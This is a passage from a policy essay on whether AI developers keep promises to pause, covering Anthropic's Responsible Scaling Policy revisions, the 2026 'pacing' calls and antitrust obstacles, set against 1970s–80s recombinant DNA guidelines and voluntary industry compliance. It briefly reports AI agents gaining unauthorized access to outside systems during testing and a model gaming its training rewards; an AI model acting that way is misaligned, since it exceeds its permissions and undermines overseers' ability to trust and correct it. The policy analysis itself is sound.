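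A government can penalize the cheater alone. The Berggruen Institute's *the humility of bioscientists* quotes Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of gene editing, on how China treated the scientist who edited human embryos. Besides jailing him, the authorities shut his laboratory and canceled his funding. These penalties were far heavier than any that scientists faced in 1974, but they came after the edited babies were born. A penalty has to be clear in advance to deter anyone, and he probably did not expect this one, since he announced the births himself.

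The threat of punishment also has to be believable. If companies in the starting case think the government will punish only half of the breaches it detects, the expected loss falls from 16 to 8, and continuing becomes the better choice again. A government that sees its leading AI company as a national asset may well hesitate to punish it. Governments also cannot easily punish foreign companies, so domestic companies still have to guess what their foreign rivals will do.

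Government backing could help even without punishment. American antitrust law can forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, but Congress could exempt a safety pause. A government could also run the inspections, since companies are unlikely to open their laboratories to one another, and set the end date, so that companies wouldn't have to guess when their rivals will start again.

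## What AI developers have done with their promises to pause

In the summer of 2022 Anthropic finished training the first version of its chatbot Claude and held it back for more safety testing. That November OpenAI released ChatGPT and became the best-known AI company in the world. Google had demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because it worried about its reputation. Less than four months after ChatGPT came out, Google released Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA.

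Anthropic and Google each held back alone, fell behind a rival, and then released a chatbot anyway. Paul Berg's laboratory had lost the credit for gene cloning in much the same way. One would expect this if competition keeps firms from pausing by themselves. The later record is more mixed, because AI companies have since qualified or withdrawn most of their formal promises to stop, but in 2026 two of them slowed down without waiting for anyone else.

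### The open letter of March 2023

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers. It called on governments to impose a pause if the developers did not agree to one quickly.

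Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none of the laboratories could be confident the others would follow. The letter also asked for much more than Berg's committee had in 1974, because it covered the main business of companies whose leaders mostly had not signed. Elon Musk did sign, in the same month he incorporated a new AI company, xAI, which released its first model that November.

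It would have been hard to tell whether a company was complying with the letter's call for a pause, because a gap between training runs looks the same from outside. In April 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. He had criticized the letter, so OpenAI was probably just following its own schedule.

Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the letter came too early, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or do much deceiving or hacking. He compares studying their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His objection is reasonable, since the biologists of 1974 at least had a meeting to prepare and risks to assess. But by the time models are worth studying, they also have great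 commercial value, so a pause costs companies far more.

### From conditions about danger to conditions about rivals

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It loosely modeled the policy's AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels used by laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Those biosafety levels are closely related to the P1 to P4 levels in the NIH Guidelines. The policy required Anthropic to have stricter safeguards in place once a model reached a specified capability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. If its models improved faster than its safeguards, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release until the safeguards caught up.

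The policy committed the developer to halt under certain conditions, and ordinary competition was not a reason to break that commitment. It allowed looser rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies jointly made a similar promise. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or release the model. The text made no exception for companies whose rivals were less careful. But each company chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether a model had crossed it. By the deadline, xAI had published only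 a draft of its framework.

The companies soon wrote exceptions of their own:

- Anthropic's October 2024 revision included a footnote about a rival that reached a dangerous capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own requirements, because it would be adding little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to act.
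- Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. Whether the company adopted them might depend on whether others did.
- OpenAI's April 2025 framework allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the overall risk had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also have to remain more protective than the other developer.

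OpenAI's exception is the easiest of the three to check because the company has to announce it, but all three are hard to reconcile with what the companies agreed to in Seoul.

Anthropic also adjusted its policy in smaller ways. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in March 2025 the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it was building models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for level 3 to exclude sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected at that level. Anthropic's reason for the change was that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. That reason may well be sound, but the company still relaxed the standard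 shortly before it had to meet it.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy on 24 February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) drops the company's earlier commitment to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It separates the safeguards Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of its competitors from those it recommends for the whole industry. Of the industry-wide safeguards, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The new version also drops fixed lists of controls for future safety levels. Instead, a developer should make a strong argument that its model is safe enough.

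Anthropic kept much of the rest of its policy, including capability thresholds, the level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, an officer responsible for the policy, and a way for staff to report breaches anonymously. It also added two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals that the company will grade itself on but does not treat as binding. Risk Reports, due every three to six months, explain how dangerous Anthropic thinks its models are and why it considers the risk justified. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a sufficiently powerful model and leaves out important information.

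What remains of the promise to halt is in an appendix on competitors. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, it covers three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
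| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety, and to delay as needed until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay anything |

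Anthropic has not promised to delay anything in the most likely situation, where several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Its first promise requires a clear lead, and Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Its second requires strong evidence about every competitor's safety, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

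Both promises to delay also depend on what counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February. In version 3.0, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In version 3.4, it must be able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must have roughly doubled the rate of progress. The July revision added that faster research does not count if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Two months later Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, but Anthropic decides whether that is fast enough to trigger the promise.

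### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, Washington had lost interest in safety rules. Third, one company probably could not meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, RAND's highest standard for protecting model weights is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

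The policy also contains an argument about collective action. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. That could leave the world less safe than if nobody had stopped.

Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting that it might not keep its promise, when it could have avoided the problem by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them. But Anthropic also states in the policy that the situation described there "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise before the promise had required the company to give anything up, so nobody will learn whether the company would have kept it.

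Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Time that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Even an ambiguous threshold forces a company to explain itself when a model gets close. The Risk Reports may provide some of that explanation, but they describe the risk without requiring the company to stop.

The effect on other companies may matter more. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have now made some of their caution depend on how careful the others are. These clauses give each company a reason to stay careful as long as the others do, but if one stops, they free the other two to be less careful. Under the old policy, one company was supposed to stop regardless of what the others did, and the others could plan around that.

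In April 2026 Anthropic added a statement that it might pause even when the appendix did not require it to. By July it had changed the wording to say that it "would strongly consider" doing so. This is closer to a description of the company's attitude than to a promise, although Anthropic later slowed down several times.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

On 5 June 2026 Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. It expected to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier did the same in a way that everyone could verify. On 1 June it had filed confidentially to sell shares, and on 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, which topped the major benchmarks, according to The Next Web. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the call was genuine and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario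 Amodei, wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*).

Anthropic had offered to slow down only if its rivals did, so the release does not show that the offer was insincere. That condition also meant that Anthropic gave up nothing by making the offer. The offer does suggest that Anthropic sees itself as a company that would rather pause than race if it could trust its rivals.

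In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had gained unauthorized access to outside computer systems during testing. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow AI development if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signers included Amodei, two of his cofounders and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours.

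Like the Berg letter, and unlike the letter of 2023, this one came from people who did the work it concerned. But Berg and his colleagues announced which of their own experiments they would put off, while the AI employees asked the government to make a slowdown possible and did not stop any work in the meantime.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposes slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up. His plan has three steps: embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first. Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

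The four biggest laboratories took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The day before the essay appeared, *Sam Altman says OpenAI open to slower AI development amid safety scrutiny* (The News International, 2026) reported that Altman had told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down. After the essay appeared, he wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". Musk replied only "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also backed the idea.

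Altman acknowledged that slowing down would have downsides but said it would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). But none of the three named a training run that his company would delay, or for how long. OpenAI postponed its share offering, but that does not delay a model. In October Altman explained to OpenAI's employees three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find pacing hard, and getting every frontier developer to agree on how to do it even harder.

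Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, was more specific. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text.) The company would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before developers use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a full pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

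### What companies actually delayed

A delay is better evidence than an endorsement, because it uses up time that a rival could exploit. The main cases in which OpenAI or Anthropic held something back on safety grounds are these:

| When | Company | What it held back | Length | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI | The full version of GPT-2 | Nine months | Small, since GPT-2 was not a commercial product |
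| 2022–2023 | Anthropic | The first Claude | More than six months | The chance to launch before ChatGPT |
| 2022–2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | Seven months | Not disclosed |
| July–August 2025 | OpenAI | A model with downloadable weights | About three weeks | Not disclosed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Part of a training run | Three days of training discarded | Three days of computing |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Changes to its training tasks | About a month | Staff time |
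| April–June 2026 | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | About two months | Not disclosed |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks | "Great cost and delays" to research, from this and other security work |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Not disclosed |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Not disclosed |
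| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Not disclosed |

Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for doing well. According to *OpenAI Paces the Frontier*, in the newsletter mtslive, the August pause was the first time in its ten years that OpenAI had, on its own, stopped training for safety reasons. Its earlier delays had all been to releases.

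OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: the agents' intrusions and early evidence that the hacking ability of an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. The framework therefore seems to have had some influence on the decision. OpenAI also estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20% as much computing as the work it monitored. It will need that extra computing for much longer than two weeks.

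According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training in February because the model had started gaming its rewards. In April the company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. In August it paused training only on riskier tasks, and most of that training had resumed by the end of the month.

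These delays are evidence against the simple prediction that competing firms will never slow down alone. OpenAI stopped for two weeks without any assurance that Anthropic would do the same. But the 2026 delays were easier for the companies than the pause people asked for in 2023 would have been, because they were short and both companies kept selling their existing models. OpenAI and Anthropic also announced their summer pauses only after most of the paused work had resumed or the fixed period had ended, so rivals had little chance to take advantage.

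Anthropic says it delayed pretraining mainly to secure its weights and improve alignment, and that it was not responding to an incident. Much of this work also made business sense, because a model that cheats on its training tasks is a worse product, and stolen weights would give a competitor a model that Anthropic had paid to develop. As with Genentech's synthetic insulin gene, safety and profit favored the same choice. Even if a company is sincere, such cases cannot show what it would do if the two clearly conflicted.

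The six-week delay is the hardest to explain away. Amodei called it "very substantial" given how close the companies are, and six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) reports that the delay runs from November to January. Anthropic announced it less than two weeks after its shares began trading. In August, Heath's *Will Anthropic slow down?* (2026) had suggested that the market might have reacted strongly if OpenAI had been a public company when it paused. Anthropic's founders were evidently willing to take that risk, though they also control a majority of the votes.

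Outsiders could see that GPT-2 and GPT-4 were released late, though not exactly why. They cannot see when a training run would otherwise have started, so the evidence for the training delays comes mostly from the companies themselves. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but not always. He objects more fundamentally that even the best practices in the industry are "woefully inadequate" for what the companies are trying to build.

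### Why the companies cannot simply agree

US law might prevent the leading developers from slowing down together, even if they all wanted to. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without considering the justification. A joint pause is, on its face, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

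Felstead, an AI policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, doubts that safety would be a reliable defense even if a court weighed the benefits. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition led to dangerous work, but in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument as a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. A court might be more sympathetic when the danger is a catastrophe that would fall mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation, triple damages, class actions, and state attorneys general who can sue regardless of what federal officials decide.

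The risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that works in five steps:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. Other developers are notified and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and find a way to reduce it.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety standard set beforehand.

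If each company decides for itself whether to pause, under only public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, since one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product. Commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause believable, but a plaintiff would also use them to prove that an agreement existed. Companies are free to guess what their rivals will do, but they take a legal risk if they assure each other of their plans.

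Anthropic's appendix probably avoids this problem, because the company makes those promises alone and only watches what other companies do. The law also lets any company pause on its own, so it does not excuse how weak the individual promises are.

Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have been reviewing their advice on collaboration between competitors, could explain when they would tolerate a safety pause. Alternatively, Congress could require developers to stop at specified thresholds, since developers who stop because the law requires it are not conspiring. Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies because they could use safety as cover for ordinary collusion. Amodei also acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

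### What would settle whether the promises hold

A company that kept to a damaging pause while a rival pulled ahead would be the most informative case. No developer has clearly done that since Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, and Anthropic has far more to lose now. A pause by a company that was already behind would be even stronger evidence, because the delay would hurt it more than it would hurt a leader.

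Outsiders could learn from such a case only if the company announced the pause before it began and named the training run, the length of the delay and the conditions for resuming. Someone with access to its computing records would need to confirm the dates. Anthropic would also have to say so whenever it believed one of the situations in its appendix had arisen. Otherwise, if it never delays anything under those clauses, outsiders won't know whether it broke its promise or the promise never applied.

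Anthropic's 14-day wait should be easier to check, because it has a fixed length and applies to every model that advances the frontier. Evaluators inside the company could record when each model finished training and when researchers first used it to improve the next one. Even one exception, made because a competitor had just released something better, would suggest that competitive pressure can override the commitment.

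Developers' willingness to coordinate can also be tested. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a specific plan. If the developers that endorsed pacing in September submitted a joint plan with dates, inspections and penalties, they would learn how much of the obstacle is legal. If the department approved the plan and they still did not sign it, the law would no longer explain their failure to coordinate.

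The next evidence may come in January 2027, when Anthropic expects to start pretraining, though it has said it will wait longer if necessary. Starting on time would be weak evidence unless the company also showed it had finished the security and alignment work that justified the delay. If that work was unfinished and a rival had just released a better model, a further delay would be much stronger evidence than the first six-week delay.

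## How private firms complied voluntarily with the NIH Guidelines

Like AI developers that promise to pause, genetic engineering companies around 1980 were usually not legally required to follow safety rules. The NIH Guidelines covered all recombinant DNA work at any institution that received NIH funding for such research, including experiments funded by others, but did not cover companies without that funding.

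*Impacts of Applied Genetics*, a 1981 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes the government's attempts to close this gap. In March 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that no existing law, or combination of laws, clearly covered all the research. It asked for a new law, but the bills in Congress failed. In December 1978 the Food and Drug Administration said it would propose its own regulations on recombinant DNA, but it never issued them.

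In May 1979 the RAC voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support making the guidelines mandatory for institutions without NIH funding. Joseph Califano, the secretary of the department that included NIH, went ahead with a voluntary scheme instead, and NIH added it to the guidelines in January 1980 as Part VI, "Voluntary Compliance". That same month Senator Adlai Stevenson introduced a bill that would have required companies to tell the government about their genetic engineering work, but Congress took no action on it.

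### What a company submitted

Part VI offered companies most of the services that NIH gave its own grantees. Talbot and the Office of Technology Assessment describe a procedure that worked roughly like this by late 1980:

1. The company sets up a biosafety committee like a university's. It may send NIH the list of members, and NIH checks that the committee meets the guidelines.
2. The company may register experiments, ask NIH what a rule means, or ask it to certify a new combination of host organism and plasmid.
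3. Before submitting anything sensitive, the company can ask the department's freedom-of-information officer to review it.
4. To grow more than ten liters of culture, the company applies to NIH and encloses the registration document it filed with its own committee.
5. The RAC discusses the application, in closed session if it contains trade secrets, and recommends a decision and a containment level. NIH's director then decides.
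6. The company's own committee checks that the plant meets that level. A group from the RAC may visit, but only to gather information.

A company had to reapply to increase the volume further, which many in the industry considered unnecessary. But a company that ignored the procedure or broke the conditions of an approval faced no penalty from NIH.

Companies worried more about competitors learning their trade secrets than about punishment. Whale (1977), in *Memorandum on Disclosure of Confidential Information Under Recombinant DNA Statute*, warned that the kind of disclosure Congress was considering would essentially eliminate the prospects for patenting. Fredrickson, NIH's director, acknowledged that the agency had only a limited ability to protect commercial data.

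The freedom-of-information officer's review dealt with this problem by letting companies withhold material that the officer decided was not a trade secret, even if it was important for judging safety.

### Lilly and the ten-liter limit

A company hoping to sell a product made by recombinant bacteria would eventually need to grow more than the ten liters allowed under the NIH Guidelines. Eli Lilly, the drug company that had hired Genentech to develop human insulin, was the first to ask for an exception. Its vice president of research, Irving Johnson, gives the company's account in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* (1983). Lilly had halted its recombinant DNA work until after the Asilomar conference, even though it was a private company. But Johnson writes that industry never considered the ten-liter limit reasonable. He says the limit was based on the largest volume that ordinary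 laboratory centrifuges could conveniently handle, and that nobody had suggested a bigger culture of a safe organism was more dangerous.

Johnson was right that volume does not make a harmless bacterium harmful. But if the experts were wrong that the bacterium was harmless, a leak from a factory tank would release far more of it than a laboratory spill would.

Lilly applied in June 1979, a month after the RAC's vote for compulsory rules and before Part VI was formally in place. The RAC recommended approval that September, and NIH's director agreed about a month later. The company then expanded in stages:

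| Date | Volume of culture | Multiple of the original limit |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 150 liters | 15 |
| 1980 | 2,000 liters | 200 |
| By February 1983 | 10,000 gallons (about 38,000 liters) | About 3,800 |

The request for 2,000 liters included detailed engineering specifications for the equipment and monitoring systems, and the proposed operating procedures. Representatives of the RAC and NIH also visited the plant beforehand to see how Lilly would contain the bacteria. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency, separately inspected Lilly's facilities and published a favorable report.

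This was a real review, and Lilly gave outsiders more access than the law required. But the RAC was poorly equipped to judge what it saw. It had no expert in industrial fermentation until January 1981, after it had considered both of Lilly's requests. In March 1980 its members were unsure which federal or state safety rules covered drug companies' ordinary fermentation equipment.

Johnson says that Lilly and other companies worked with NIH, the Food and Drug Administration and the drug industry's trade association to develop the compliance procedures. Their involvement may have made the procedures more practical, since NIH knew little about factories, but it also meant that the companies helped design their own review.

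Other companies followed Lilly. By the summer of 1983 NIH had approved large-scale production of human growth hormone, somatostatin and interferon as well as insulin, and Talbot mentions no refusals.

### A stamp of approval without authority

In June 1980 the RAC debated whether it should review commercial production at all. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds". She argued that it achieved none of the aims of regulation and lost the benefits of being unregulated. The committee was approving industrial projects without any authority over them.

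The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) mostly judged what a company had chosen to send it. After September 1980, the company's own biosafety committee was responsible for confirming that the plant met the required standard. The RAC's approval could therefore mislead people, who might reasonably assume that a federal committee had checked the factory and would keep checking it.

Trade secrecy further weakened the reviews. Some RAC members objected to closed sessions on industrial applications and did not attend them. Their protest was understandable, but it left the decisions to colleagues more comfortable with secrecy, and the committee lost some expertise.

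An earlier application shows why that loss could matter. The applicant wanted to use DNA from a species that could make a potent nerve poison, but did not mention the poison. The RAC rejected the application only because one of its members happened to know the species. The Office of Technology Assessment does not say whether the applicant was a company. Reviewers can catch such an omission only if the application names the species and one of them knows about that species.

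NIH did not want to be a regulator either. Its director told the RAC at the June meeting that NIH must avoid that role because its mission was to promote biomedical research. Most of the speakers wanted the regulatory agencies to take over. But the committee coordinating those agencies had been studying the problem since January without deciding what it could do, and the head of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration expected her agency to need about two more years to set its policy. The RAC kept reviewing applications largely because no other body would do it.

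### What NIH could do to an academic

NIH had much more power over scientists who depended on its grants, as it showed in the case of Martin Cline. Cline headed the division of hematology and oncology at the medical school of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In May 1979 he asked a university committee to approve a plan for transferring genes into patients with sickle cell disease. The committee still had not decided in July 1980, when Cline went ahead with gene transfers in two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. Both had thalassemia, another inherited blood disease.

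According to the federal Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine* (1982), an Israeli committee asked both UCLA and NIH whether Cline's experiment came under the NIH Guidelines, then approved a plan that did not involve recombinant DNA. Cline used recombinant genes anyway because he thought they were more likely to work and would not add to the risk. He told the Israeli doctors what he had done by telephone after he had returned home. UCLA's committee had rejected his original plan because it wanted more experiments in mice first.

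Cline lost both money and position:

- UCLA asked him to step down temporarily as division chief during its investigation, according to The Harvard Crimson's *UCLA to Investigate Geneticist* (1980).
- NIH withheld $162,283 that would have continued his grant for gene-transfer research in mice.
- NIH required advance approval for any new research he did on people, and for any recombinant DNA project that came under the guidelines.
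- Two other NIH institutes attached conditions to his existing grants.
- Reviewers of his future grant applications would see NIH's report on the case.

*Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history Robert Cook-Deegan wrote for the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, adds that Cline resigned as chair of his department and had to show reviewers the report for three years. Cline complained on appeal that UCLA's committee was slow and lacked expertise, but the board upheld the sanctions.

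NIH could do all this even though Cline had run the experiments overseas and paid for them partly with nonfederal money. It had this power because UCLA received NIH funds and Cline needed more of them. If a company without NIH funding had broken the same guidelines, NIH would have had no grant to withhold.

Cook-Deegan considers Cline's violation of the rules protecting human subjects much more serious than his breach of the recombinant DNA guidelines, so his penalties were not only for breaching the guidelines. NIH also used its power unevenly. The investigations of UCSF's 1977 insulin breach ended without further action, but Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, who had not broken the guidelines, could not use his NIH grants for recombinant DNA research for five months while investigators looked into missing paperwork. Still, NIH grantees knew that an investigation alone could stop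 their work.

### Why companies complied anyway

The best explanation for firms' voluntary compliance is that it was cheap, especially for drug companies. In April 1980 NIH published recommendations for containing recombinant organisms in large-scale production. Apart from the need for permission to grow cultures larger than ten liters, these were mostly measures similar to those drug manufacturers already took to keep their products clean. A sealed tank that keeps stray microbes out also keeps recombinant ones in. New companies could also design their plants with the rules in mind, which costs less than altering a finished plant.

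Laboratory research was also becoming easier to do under the guidelines. By the end of 1980, about 85% of permitted experiments needed only the lowest levels of containment, and about 97% required no federal registration or review.

Some rules did hurt companies. A ban on cloning the hepatitis B virus gave two European groups a head start of about a year, and some drug companies had to wait while they built better containment facilities. These cases are the best evidence that American companies would follow a rule that hurt them. But the Office of Technology Assessment called the information on competitive disadvantage scanty and did not name the companies that held back.

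Liability gave companies another reason to comply. If an accident led to a lawsuit, a court would probably have treated the NIH Guidelines as the standard of reasonable care, so a company that had ignored them would almost certainly have looked negligent. The victim would still have had to show that the company's organism caused the harm, which could be hard with an ordinary infection, although an unusual engineered microbe might be easy to trace to its maker.

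An example with invented numbers shows how much this could weaken the deterrent. Suppose that skipping a $50,000 precaution adds a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident that does $10 million of damage. If victims could prove their case only one time in five, the company's expected liability would be 0.001 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $2,000. Fear of lawsuits would then justify a $1,000 precaution but not a $50,000 one. A small company also cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of an enormous claim adds little. Liability therefore explains compliance best if compliance was already cheap.

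Fear of legislation probably mattered most in 1977 and 1978, when a federal law seemed inevitable. A scandal could have revived the bills, but the threat of legislation had largely passed by the time Part VI came into force. The Office of Technology Assessment worried that newer companies, which had not lived through those years and were trying to catch up with their rivals, might be tempted to take shortcuts.

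Local law required some of the compliance, so not all of it was voluntary. Berkeley, for example, required private research to follow the guidelines. Several other towns and the states of New York and Maryland also had laws on recombinant DNA. But Talbot and the Office of Technology Assessment don't list Indianapolis, where Lilly was based, or South San Francisco, where Genentech was based, among the places with such laws. By 1981, officials were doing little under the local laws.

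There is less evidence about investors. NIH's approval would have reassured anyone thinking of buying shares in a company that needed to scale up production, and Genentech went public in October 1980, while the RAC was reviewing requests to scale up. So the stamp of approval that bothered King may have been one thing companies wanted from the scheme. This is an inference from the interests of companies and investors, and no investor or executive is known to have said it.

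Drug companies also had reason to stay on good terms with the government because they would eventually need the Food and Drug Administration to approve their products. Faster patent decisions were a smaller incentive. *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions* describes a process that could shorten the wait for a decision by as much as six months. To qualify, applicants doing recombinant DNA research had to certify that they followed the NIH Guidelines, except for any parts that would cause them to lose their patent or proprietary rights.

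Most of these incentives were strongest for established drug companies, which already had suitable equipment, assets worth suing for and a regulator to satisfy. A small company making industrial chemicals had fewer reasons to comply, so its compliance would have been a better test of the scheme than Lilly's.

### Compliance that nobody checked

By the summer of 1983, 51 companies had registered biosafety committees with NIH. Talbot gives no total for the companies doing recombinant DNA work, so the number does not show what share of the industry took part. A company could also register a committee without following its advice. Judith Johnson told Congress in 1982 that most companies complied, but she gave no figures.

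Almost nothing is known about the companies that did not register. Some may have followed the guidelines without telling NIH, perhaps to protect their secrets. Others may have done only small or exempt experiments, and some may have ignored the rules, but NIH had no way to tell these groups apart.

The Office of Technology Assessment found no evidence that any company had broken the guidelines, but it knew of three violations by researchers who were required to follow them. On these counts alone, companies appear to have behaved better than universities. That may be true, since a drug company with trained operators and lawyers could well be more careful than a laboratory staffed by competitive graduate students.

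But outsiders could discover problems at universities much more easily than at companies. Rumors exposed the UCSF breach, an environmental group found Thomas's missing paperwork by requesting government records, and in another case the investigator's graduate students seem to have raised the first questions. A company could keep its records from the government, and its employees had to consider their jobs and their duty of confidentiality before speaking to anyone. The absence of known violations at companies is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

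The loosening of the rules also makes the record harder to interpret. After the July 1981 exemption for *E. coli* K-12, which Lilly used for insulin, an experiment that would have broken the guidelines in 1979 might have complied with them. Companies had less to comply with as fears about the risks faded, so nobody learned whether they would have kept complying if the rules had become stricter as the industry grew.

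NIH's *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1994) still had a section on voluntary compliance. By then, growing more than ten liters of culture generally required approval only from an institution's own biosafety committee, so a participating company could review its own production.

In 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment suggested that Congress could require every institution doing recombinant DNA work, including companies, to report regularly to a federal agency for a limited number of years. One stated purpose was to measure how well voluntary compliance was working. The reports would list each project's organisms, culture volumes and containment levels, and the agency could demand corrections if they were vague or inconsistent. The proposal would have added paperwork for companies and universities, but it did not require stricter containment. Congress never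 passed such a law.

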